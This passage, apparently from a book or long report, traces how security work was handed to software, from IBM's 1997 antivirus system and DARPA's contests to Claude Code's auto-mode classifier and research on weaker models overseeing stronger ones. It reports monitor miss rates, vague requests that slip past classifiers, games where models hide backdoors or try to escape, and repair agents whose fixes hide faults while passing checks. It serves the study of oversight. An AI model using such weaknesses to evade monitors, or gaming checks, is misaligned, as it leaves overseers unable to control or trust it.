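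Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1997), in *Blueprint for a computer immune system*, expected the internet to upset this balance. Their argument came from epidemiology. Suppose each infected computer infects $\beta$ others a day, and defenders clean a fraction $\delta$ of the infected computers a day. While most computers are still healthy, the number infected after $t$ days is roughly

$$I(t)=I_0\,e^{(\beta-\delta)t}$$

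where $I_0$ is the number at the start. The virus dies out if $\delta$ is larger than $\beta$ and spreads if it is smaller. If email makes viruses spread a hundred times faster, defenders have to clean up a hundred times faster as well, which human analysts can't do. Viruses would soon spread without human help, so the researchers concluded that defenders would have to "remove humans from the response loop as well".

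Geer relied on the same premise about speed in his talk 18 years later. Kephart had also pointed out in an earlier paper, *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, that people were writing new viruses at an accelerating rate, which corresponds to Geer's concern about volume.

The system's software on a customer's computer watched for suspicious changes. For example, if a program file had changed but the software could still reconstruct the exact original from it, a virus had probably attached itself, because ordinary updates change too much for that. The software sent a sample to IBM's laboratory, where a computer ran the virus among decoy programs until the virus infected them. The computer compared infected decoys with clean copies to identify the parts of the virus that never varied. It then chose a signature from those parts, usually 16 to 24 bytes long, that was unlikely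 to occur in legitimate software, judging by a collection of about 20,000 ordinary programs. It tested the signature and the instructions for removing the virus on the decoys, then sent both to the customer.

The laboratory's part took less than two minutes for most viruses that infect program files and about five for viruses that hide in documents. IBM's tests suggested that the signatures the machine chose caused fewer false alarms than those chosen by human experts, so in 1997 the machine was arguably better than the experts at this one tiny task.

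The researchers nevertheless left people several chances to refuse. Administrators could inspect a sample before it left the company and hold back the cure when it arrived, and users could decline to have a file disinfected. The researchers insisted that manual control over delivery must always remain available, but predicted that customers would increasingly let updates through unattended as they got used to the system, even if it became no cleverer.

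IBM passed its antivirus business to Symantec in 1998, and Symantec later sold a version of the system. In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm confirmed the forecast about speed, infecting most of its 75,000 victims within ten minutes. Even the immune system would have been too slow, because although it could write a signature in two minutes, IBM expected updating 1,000 computers at one customer to take up to half an hour, and reaching customers everywhere to take hours. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, and computers that had it were safe, so preparing in advance worked far better against an attack that fast than any reaction, automated or not.

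### How the Cyber Grand Challenge worked

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, the 2016 tournament that persuaded Geer that programs would soon do expert security work, went further than IBM. Its machines had to find undisclosed flaws, write the repairs and decide whether to install them. Seven machines competed in the final, cut off from outside help by an air gap. Over 96 rounds, the organisers gave them 82 small network services with planted flaws. Each machine had to keep its own copies running while attacking its rivals' copies.

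Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won, as DARPA (2016) confirmed after auditing the results. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, ForAllSecure's chief executive, Brumley (2018), explains that Mayhem found flaws mainly through fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing means running a program on vast numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. Symbolic execution means treating the input as an unknown and working out which values would take the program down each path. Suppose a program crashes only when three times a number in the input, plus seven, equals 40,000. Random inputs would hardly ever include the right number, but solving the equation gives 13,331. Fuzzing produced 67% of Mayhem's final discoveries and symbolic execution 33%, though symbolic execution often helped fuzzing reach the right part of the code.

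Mayhem repaired programs by rewriting their machine code. It added general safeguards that make many kinds of attack harder, and it inserted a check at the location of each known flaw. It then ran tests it had generated to see whether the new version still worked and how much slower it was. To prove that a rival's program was vulnerable, a machine had to crash it in a precisely controlled way or extract secret data from its memory.

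Whether to install a finished repair was a separate decision, and the scoring made it a difficult one. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the rules they helped to design. In each round, each service earned

$$\text{score}=A\times S\times E$$

Availability, $A$, ran from 0 to 1. It fell if the service failed tests of its normal functions, or if the repair increased its running time or memory use by more than 5%. Security, $S$, was 2 if no rival had broken into the service and 1 if any had. The last term, $E$, rewarded attacks, rising from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the machine had broken into. Because the terms were multiplied, a service that was perfectly secure but did nothing scored zero. Installing a repair also set availability to zero for one round, to simulate taking a real system offline, and gave rivals a chance to study the new version.

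Under these rules, machines lost points by repairing services just in case. Leaving attack points aside, a service that nobody breaks into earns 2 points a round. Repairing it in advance loses 2 points, for the round it spends offline. Waiting loses 3 points if an attack succeeds, one in the round of the attack and two during the repair. Rivals broke into 20 of the 82 services, so waiting lost an average of $3\times 20/82$, or about 0.7 points per service, compared with 2 for repairing everything. This calculation assumes that machines notice every attack at once and that their first repair works. Price and colleagues likewise conclude that several teams lost points by repairing services too early.

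### What the 2016 result showed

According to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, a page by a member of the second-placed team, Mayhem ranked first of the seven machines in availability but sixth in both attack and defence. It won $2 million even though it stopped working for roughly the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly.

In *The Only Winning Move*, the security researcher fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's data to calculate that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points. That would have earned third place and $750,000, behind Mayhem's 270,042 and the runner-up's 262,036. The estimate may be too high, since some attacks that failed against repaired services might have succeeded against the original ones.

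The result may mean that automated repair was not yet worth having, or that the contest had too few working attacks and doing nothing would have been disastrous with more of them. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) allows for the first possibility but draws the lesson that scoring security with a single number can encourage bad habits. A company that judged its automated defences by uptime alone might well choose a machine that does nothing.

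The machines' mistakes support the first reading to some extent. At least two of them badly slowed their own services with flawed repairs. One could detect that its services had stopped working but kept such repairs in place, because its builders had removed the code for responding to such failures at the last minute. Another withdrew good repairs after an unrelated program slowed the computer they shared. These errors came mainly from misjudging the effects of the machines' own actions, rather than from misunderstanding software flaws.

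After winning, Mayhem entered the annual hacking contest for human teams and came last of 15, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, though it was ahead of some teams for two of the three days. DARPA had thus given complete authority over repairs to machines that were worse than expert hackers. It could take that risk because a mistake would lose the machine's owners some points and a chance at a prize, while a mistake in a hospital might have done far more harm.

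### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, held its final in August 2025. The machines now used language models and worked on real open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by researchers who include members of the winning team, reports that seven systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws in projects such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Teams could not touch their systems after deploying them (*PatchIsland*, 2026). But the systems had less authority than Mayhem in one respect, because they submitted repairs to the organisers for scoring and did not install them on anything that people were using.

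DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier. They repaired 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. A repair took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote repairs for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws and 12 repairs.

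The most widely quoted figure, about $152, is the average cost per task, not per repair. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be proving that a flaw exists, repairing it, judging whether a reported flaw is real, or matching up these results. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw repaired. The $8,300 figure overstates what a single user would pay, because seven teams often did the same work. A realistic price for a repair probably lies between $152 and $8,300.

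Team Atlanta, led by researchers at Georgia Tech, won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Two strong competitors stopped making progress partway through, probably because Wireshark, which needs about a terabyte of space once built, had filled their disks. A third ran out of memory and never recovered. An engineer could have fixed any of these problems, but the rules did not allow anyone to intervene. Companies that remove people from their defences would risk the same sort of failure.

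Some of the repairs were wrong in ways that no automatic check detected. The systems tested each repair by rebuilding the program, repeating the attack and running the project's own tests, but 16–21% of the repairs submitted by the more accurate finalists were still wrong. The researchers also ran two simpler AI agents for comparison. Experts read the agents' repairs that had passed every check and found that 38% and 46% were wrong. One common mistake was to end an infinite loop by stopping the program after a fixed number of steps, which hides the fault without fixing it. Another repair blocked a dangerous kind of link in compressed files but also rewrote harmless links.

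### AI repair agents in 2026

The agents improved quickly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a February test of ten combinations of models and tools on the same 63 flaws. Each agent received the input that caused the crash and had three attempts at a repair. The best correctly repaired about 45 flaws, up from 33 for an agent that used a 2025 model. But about 20% of the best agent's repairs that passed every automatic check were still wrong, as were about 40% of the weakest agent's. The most common fault was a change in the program's normal behaviour. At the best agent's rate, a company that let it install 2,000 such repairs overnight would end up with about 400 wrong ones.

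Results were much worse for harder flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), a study for the security company 1Password, tested two leading models on six complex flaws. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, reports that only 26% of the repairs fully worked without changing the software's behaviour. In 53.9% of cases, the models left the flaw open, added a new one or did both.

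The 26% figure is too low to describe AI repair in general. Wheeler notes that the study chose complex flaws, and that the security firm Trail of Bits found serious problems with its methods. Some prompts specified the wrong fix, and others prohibited the agents from testing their work. By the firm's count, 86% of the repairs blocked the attack that came with the flaw. But that is a much easier standard than closing the flaw, since an attacker can look for another way in. The success rate depends heavily on the kind of flaws a company has, and 1Password's are closer to the kind that cause emergencies.

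Companies that sell repair agents mostly still leave the final decision to a person. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* (2026), Marcelo Oliveira of the code-hosting company GitHub says that its agent tests its own repairs but customers decide which ones to accept. He reports that customers using an earlier version cleared their backlog of flaws four times as fast as those relying on people alone, though this measures how many repairs people accept, not how many are correct. Agents from the software company Harness also write and test repairs, but developers must approve them before anything reaches users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Harness launches AI agents that triage and patch vulnerabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) got 72 repairs by its agent CodeMender into open-source projects within six months, and the projects' maintainers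 control what goes in.

This kind of approval is useful only if the reviewer understands the repair. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that, for a complex flaw, learning enough to judge someone else's repair often takes as much work as writing a good one. If so, using an agent to repair such flaws saves little time unless the reviewer checks its work less carefully.

The next step would be to let agents repair software that someone else wrote. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organisations use agents to find and fix flaws in products they have bought, without waiting for the vendor. The organisations would be safer from attack until the vendor released its own fix, but it is unclear who would be liable if their repair broke the product.

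Human approval is also more limited than it seems, because it usually comes before installation. Once a vendor's staff have approved a change, the vendor can send it to millions of computers, many of which install it without asking their owners.

### A five-second pause and a failed update

Financial markets provide a good example of protective software that works. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed in what became known as the flash crash. Trading programs played a large part, including one selling a huge number of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The price of these contracts fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

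The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which ran this market, had a system that briefly paused trading if waiting orders were about to set off a chain of trades that would move the price too far. At 2:45:28 p.m., the system paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

Nobody can be sure the pause caused the recovery, since the market might have turned then anyway. Regulators who investigated the crash found that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers returned, which fits the idea that people and programs needed a moment to reassess. But many individual shares, which traded elsewhere, kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades.

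A human supervisor could not have ordered that pause, because reading the alert would have taken longer than five seconds. The mechanism compared a possible price movement with a limit that people had chosen in advance, which didn't require knowing why the price was falling. A false alarm would have delayed traders by five seconds.

The failure of CrowdStrike's software on 19 July 2024 did much more harm. The company's protective program, Falcon, runs in the innermost part of Windows so it can see and block attacks early. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new rules for recognising attacks. One set of rules that morning required Falcon to examine the 21st item in a list of only 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

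CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but hospitals, banks and airlines relied on many of them. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next five days. Many computers crashed again at every restart, before they could receive a correction, so someone had to go to each one and delete the faulty file by hand.

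Customers had authorised Falcon to act without asking, but not all of them had agreed to take every update immediately. Some had chosen to run older versions so that other people would discover the bugs first, but that setting did not cover the rules. No person at CrowdStrike caught the mistake either. The company relied partly on an automatic checker, which had its own bug and passed the faulty rules. Afterwards CrowdStrike began to release rules in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

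### Narrowness, reversibility and authorisation

| Case | What the software could do | Who had authorised it | How people could undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper, early 1970s | Shut down copies of one program | Operators of all the computers | Easily, on at most 28 computers |
| Welchia, 2003 | Enter computers, delete a worm, install a repair, restart | Nobody | Machine by machine |
| IBM's immune system, 1997 | Write signatures and removal instructions | Customers, who could still refuse each step | By withdrawing a signature, though a botched removal could damage files |
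| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Rewrite and replace running services | DARPA and the teams | By restoring the old version, at a cost in points |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | Write repairs and submit them for scoring | DARPA and the teams | No need, since nothing went live |
| Repair agents, 2026 | Write and test repairs, usually without installing them | Software owners, who approve each repair | By rejecting the repair, or reversing it later |
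| Trading pause, 2010 | Stop one market for a few seconds | The exchange | It ended by itself |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Change the rules of a program deep inside Windows | Customers, in general terms | Often by hand, at each computer |

Giving software a narrow task limits how badly it can misjudge a situation, but not the damage it can do if it malfunctions, which depends on what it can reach. CrowdStrike's rules were meant only to recognise particular attacks, yet a faulty set of them grounded flights. CrowdStrike's Falcon software ran in the Windows kernel, where a crash stops the whole computer. In an ordinary program, the same faulty rules would probably have crashed only that program.

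Reversibility seems to matter more. The trading pause is about as safe as an automatic action can be, because trading resumes unless the system acts again. CrowdStrike's update was reversible in principle, and the company reversed it in little over an hour, but the fault had left affected computers unable to receive the correction. A company deciding what to automate should therefore ask whether it could still undo an action if the software that took it had failed.

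The number of machines affected at once matters just as much. If CrowdStrike had sent the rules to a random 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour, roughly 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would have gone without the new rules for that hour, which is far too long against an attack like Slammer. Defenders who want to react to every threat immediately have to accept that a faulty update will reach all the machines they protect at once.

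Unlike the rest, Welchia ran without advance permission, but having that permission didn't prevent the CrowdStrike outage. Customers had agreed to use the product, but not to each thing it did, and those who had tried to be more careful found that the product gave them no way to do so. Advance permission mainly provides somebody who can be held to account and can fix the problem. CrowdStrike published the correction and helped its customers recover, while Welchia's victims had to recover by themselves.

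Eight cases can't show how often such software fails, especially since most of them are famous. Every day, spam filters and antivirus programs make enormous numbers of decisions that nobody writes about. Most are probably right, and many of the errors go unnoticed.

### Delegation without superhuman intelligence

People have delegated protection to software without waiting for it to surpass human intelligence. In these cases, the software with the most freedom to act was among the simplest. An exchange let software halt one of the world's most important markets after a comparison with a fixed limit, whereas companies in 2026 let far more capable AI agents write repairs but usually not install them. Armies also gave missile defences an automatic mode. Urgency explains much of this, because most repairs can wait for a person to decide and a falling market can't. People could also specify in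 advance exactly when trading should stop, which nobody can do for every possible repair to a program.

A defender of Geer's first premise could reply that the exchange had not really handed over a decision, because its staff decided beforehand when trading should stop and the software quickly carried out their decision. That describes the trading pause fairly, but it fits IBM's system less well, since no analyst had chosen the signatures it wrote. It doesn't fit Mayhem, which weighed the risk of an attack against the drawbacks of a repair in situations its builders had never seen. Neither IBM's system nor Mayhem was smarter than people in general.

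Even when software has to use judgement, it only needs to be better than the available alternative, which may be that nobody does the job. Suppose a company has more flaws than its engineers can review. If it leaves a flaw open, there is a probability $q$ that an attacker uses it and causes a loss $H$. If it lets an agent install repairs unreviewed, a fraction $p$ of them work. The rest leave the flaw open and also cause damage $C$, for example by breaking a feature. Installing everything is better on average when

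$$(1-p)(C+qH)<qH,\qquad\text{or}\qquad C<\frac{p}{1-p}\,qH$$

If 80% of repairs are correct, as with Team Atlanta's best agent, $C$ has to be less than four times $qH$. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited fewer than 1% of known flaws in 2025. At an exploitation rate of 1%, a bad repair must do less than 4% as much damage as a successful attack. Many bad repairs would do more than that, so it is reasonable for companies to keep a person involved for now. If 95% of repairs were correct, the limit would rise to 19%, and if 99% were correct, a bad repair could do nearly as much damage as an attack and the company would still be better off overall. The case for automatic repair would be weaker if bad repairs tended to break many systems at once, as CrowdStrike's update did.

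An agent could reach a 99% success rate on routine flaws without being more intelligent than the engineers who write repairs today, because those engineers also make mistakes. If the premise that algorithms will surpass human intelligence matters, it matters for harder jobs, where nobody can easily test whether the software was right.

The 2024 outage also bears on Geer's fear that delegation is hard to reverse. CrowdStrike's security software had caused one of the most disruptive computer failures in history, yet that autumn the company reported that it was still keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers. Some were in the middle of long contracts, and CrowdStrike offered others generous terms to stay. But they also had few attractive alternatives, since a rival's product would have acted without asking too, and human analysts would have been too slow.

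## AI systems that oversee other AI systems

An exchange can pause trading when prices cross a fixed limit, but nobody can write such a limit for everything an AI agent might do to a company's files. Deleting a folder may be what the user wanted or a disaster, depending on the folder and the request. Until early 2026, a person usually judged such actions before the agent took them. AI companies have since handed much of that work to a second AI system.

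### The Etzionis' AI Guardians

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called for "AI Guardians" in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016). These programs would keep other AI programs within the law and their owners' values.

They gave three reasons why people could not do this unaided. Some programs keep learning after their release, so a driverless car that passed every test might later learn to speed from the cars around it. Many programs are also opaque, in that even their programmers can't trace how they reach a decision. And programs make so many choices by themselves that nobody could check them all as they happen.

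Different guardians would do different jobs. A Monitor would operate inside a driverless car and stop it from learning to speed. An Auditor would examine decisions that people find hard to question, such as a hospital program's treatment recommendations in intensive care. An Enforcer might warn a military contractor that hackers keep breaking in, and suspend its clearance if it ignored the warnings.

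An Interrogator would be an AI that investigates another AI after something has gone wrong. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, imagine a bank whose loan program rejects a disproportionate number of African American applicants, although the bank had ruled out using race. A court would want to know whether the programmers ignored that instruction or the program found a substitute for race in the data. No human expert could find out by reading the program, so the court would need an AI to examine it.

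The court would then have to rely on an answer it could not check. Etzioni and Etzioni admit that they have no new solution to the problem of who guards the guardians. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), they suggest that guardians would earn reputations, as human auditors do, and that a third layer of programs could oversee the second. But a reputation is informative only if people eventually learn which audits were wrong, and in the bank's case they might never find out.

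The Etzionis did not think a guardian had to be smarter than the program it oversees. They compared it to a circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison fits a speed limit, where people can define the danger in advance, much better than it fits the loan program. They also expected guardians to become smarter over time, because human intelligence was unlikely to keep pace with AI.

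The Etzionis agreed with Geer that a guardian could take individual actions without human permission, but disagreed with him about who holds final authority. They argued that only a guardian could act fast enough to call off a weapon when a child runs into the target area. If a passenger took control of a driverless car and drove dangerously, the car's program could even overrule them and pull over. But the Etzionis wanted every guardian to have an off switch, and people to have the "ultimate say" over what guardians do. A footnote in *Keeping AI Legal* reconciles the two positions: anyone who drives the car has to accept its monitor, but can always stop using the car.

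The Etzionis put people on the loop for single decisions and in charge of the system as a whole. This gives people more control when they can easily do without the system. A passenger can get out and take a bus, but a hospital that has relied on automated decisions for ten years can't easily switch them off, which is the kind of dependence Geer feared.

The idea has since become a product category. Gartner, a company that advises businesses on technology, uses the term "guardian agents" for AI that monitors other AI. *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* describes three phases in their development: first they check the quality of an AI system's output, then they observe and explain how the system works, and finally they shut down systems that go wrong. Gartner expects guardian agents to disrupt security operations and human-in-the-loop monitoring by 2029. It gives no measurements to support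 that date, and its customers include likely buyers of these products. The coding agents that already work under such checks are better evidence than this market forecast.

### One command through auto mode

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. On 24 March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, which its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes as a middle path between constant permission requests and no checks at all. A classifier, a second AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, gives most of the approvals. Auto mode became available to all users on 10 July and the default for individual and small-team subscribers on 14 August. According to Claude Code's documentation, *permission modes*, interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise.

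Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project where programmers try out changes. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

Auto mode first checks that command against a set of fixed rules. The agent can read files and edit most files in the project's folder without review, because reading changes nothing and users can inspect and reverse the edits. Deleting branches from a shared server is riskier, so the command goes to the classifier.

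The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval. It also removes the contents of web pages and files the agent has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions there. The classifier did worse when Anthropic included all this material.

The classifier then makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model checks the command again, reasoning step by step. It compares the command with more than 20 kinds of forbidden action, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. In this case, the classifier blocks the deletion because it could not be undone and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

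When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, or asks the user. The user can approve a blocked action only by naming both the action and its target. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

The user's original request still serves as permission in this system, and the classifier judges how far that permission extends. Most commands have no human in the loop. The user is on the loop while watching the screen and out of the loop while away from it.

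OpenAI released a similar feature for its agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) traces 10,000 typical actions inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the old system. The reviewing model approved 713 of these and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

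Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for using a separate reviewer. OpenAI trains the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat a request for approval as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead. They also warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### How often the checkers are wrong

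Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and found a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real use, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved.

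Anthropic could have missed fewer dangerous actions by using only the quick first decision, which missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions but raised false alarms on 8.5% of harmless ones. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the quick decision alone would stop about nine of them and block roughly 850 harmless actions. Adding the second look would stop about eight and block 40. In this example, Anthropic's choice lets through one more dangerous action to avoid about 800 false alarms, which is reasonable if the false alarms would have led people to turn the checks off. OpenAI made a similar trade with an AI model that reviews code, reasoning that people bypass defences that are slow or noisy.

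Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what people would do instead. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and later 97%. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. But by mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

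In a more direct test reported in the same announcement, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, at one point in each session, replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the person had approved, and the reverse happened in only six. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

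Anthropic, which sells auto mode, ran this study in a test environment. The testers might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk, but they would have had to be more than six times as careful to match the classifier. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

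Results were far worse when requests were deliberately vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks that made the user's aim clear but left the exact target or the extent of the possible damage unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, across 128 such scenarios, auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and raised false alarms on 19.8% of harmless ones. Another AI model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors. The test also predates several improvements to the classifier.

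The 11%, 17% and 81% miss rates are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. Auto mode is good at stopping plainly dangerous commands but poor at working out what a vague request permits. A careful person might handle vague requests better by asking what the user meant, though nobody seems to have tested people on them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

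Evaluators can also easily credit a checker for something the agent did. In an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, attackers tried to hijack the company's newest models with planted instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all of the attacks.

Users delegated approval to the classifier because approving hundreds of commands is tedious and they did it badly. Speed and superior intelligence, the two pressures in Geer's talk, had little to do with it. At launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the agent it checked could be the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. A weaker system was therefore already overseeing a stronger one, at least on tasks where the stronger one was mostly cooperative.

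### Whether a weaker model can oversee a stronger one

Researchers have borrowed a method from chess to estimate what happens when the stronger system is trying to escape oversight. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and its opponent $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

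If the overseer and the system it oversees have equal ratings, the overseer has a one in two chance of winning a contest between them. If the overseer is rated 200 points lower, it wins about one contest in four. At 400 points lower it wins 1 in 11, and at 800 points lower it wins 1 in 101.

These odds apply when neither role is easier than the other. In oversight, either the overseer or the system being overseen may have the easier role. A luggage inspector has an advantage if smugglers must pass through a scanner, but is at a disadvantage if she has ten seconds to check each suitcase.

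Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this unevenness by having language models play four games against each other. Each model played both as the overseer and as the opponent trying to defeat oversight, and got a separate rating for each role. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. They expected greater ability to raise a model's rating steadily between the minimum a game requires and perfect play, and to make no difference outside that range. They confirmed this pattern in a simple counting game.

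They used the fitted lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Role that benefits more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
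| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate's higher figure of 51.7% is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. All four percentages are for the best possible number of intermediate overseers, and they fall further as the gap widens.

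The precise figures are unreliable. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so every estimate for a 400-point gap extrapolates beyond the data. The models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers also instructed them to play a deceptive role, and a model that can invent an escape for a story might be unable to carry one out.

The slopes are more informative. In three of the games, extra ability helped the overseer more than its opponent, which is encouraging if overseers improve along with the systems they check. In Backdoor Code, it helped the opponent more. More capable models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but the overseer caught their working faults about as often as it caught those of weaker models. This doesn't show what will happen when nearly every attempt works.

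### Chains of overseers

Developers might avoid having a weak model oversee a much stronger one by working in small steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one. If that went well, the stronger model would become trusted and oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

Every link has to hold, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. Suppose that performance in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Let $G$ be the total gap in ability, $n$ the number of equal steps, and $h$ the advantage an overseer has over an opponent of the same ability. Then

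$$P(n)=\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(G/n-h)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives these results:

| Links in the chain | No advantage for the overseer | 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

If the overseer has no advantage, a chain makes things worse. An overseer wins only half the time even against an opponent of equal ability, so each link succeeds at most half the time, and every added link is another chance to fail. With a 400-point advantage, short steps are much safer than one long one, and using four links more than triples the chance of success. Beyond four links, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of shorter steps.

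Developers would therefore do better to improve the overseer's position before lengthening the chain. They could give the overseer more time, more information or the power to restrict what the other model can do. With an 800-point advantage, a single overseer would succeed half the time, and a chain of four would succeed about 88% of the time.

An 88% success rate would still be much too low for anything important. Engels and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on failure, and that risk accumulates if oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If developers had to pass such a test every month and any failure meant permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control would fall to one half after 69 months with a 1% failure rate per test, and in under seven months with a 10% rate. A 17% miss rate can be tolerable for a coding agent partly because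 deleting the wrong branch is a much smaller failure, and people can often recover from it.

The chain also assumes that each overseen model can be trusted to become the next overseer, which the games don't test. An overseer wins a game by catching or stopping its opponent, but catching a model in a bad act doesn't make the model trustworthy, and seeing it behave well once is weak evidence that it will do so again. Developers would need some way to correct the stronger model and confirm that the correction worked before promoting it to overseer. The formula also treats the links as independent, but similar models may share the same weaknesses.

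### When checking is easier than doing

A weaker overseer has an advantage when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a child can check the finished grid in a minute. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an extreme case. The checking program could be far less capable than the model that found the proof, and unable to find it itself, because it would only need to test whether each step follows fixed rules.

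Commands to a computer are harder to check because their wording may not show what they do. A command that deletes temporary files in one project can delete the source code in another, depending on the files it calls. However intelligent a model is, it can't tell these cases apart if it reads only the command and the conversation.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tried giving the checker better evidence. Their system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records the effects and sends a short report to a separate model. The system keeps the changes if that model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a requested command would damage something the user wanted to keep, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command.

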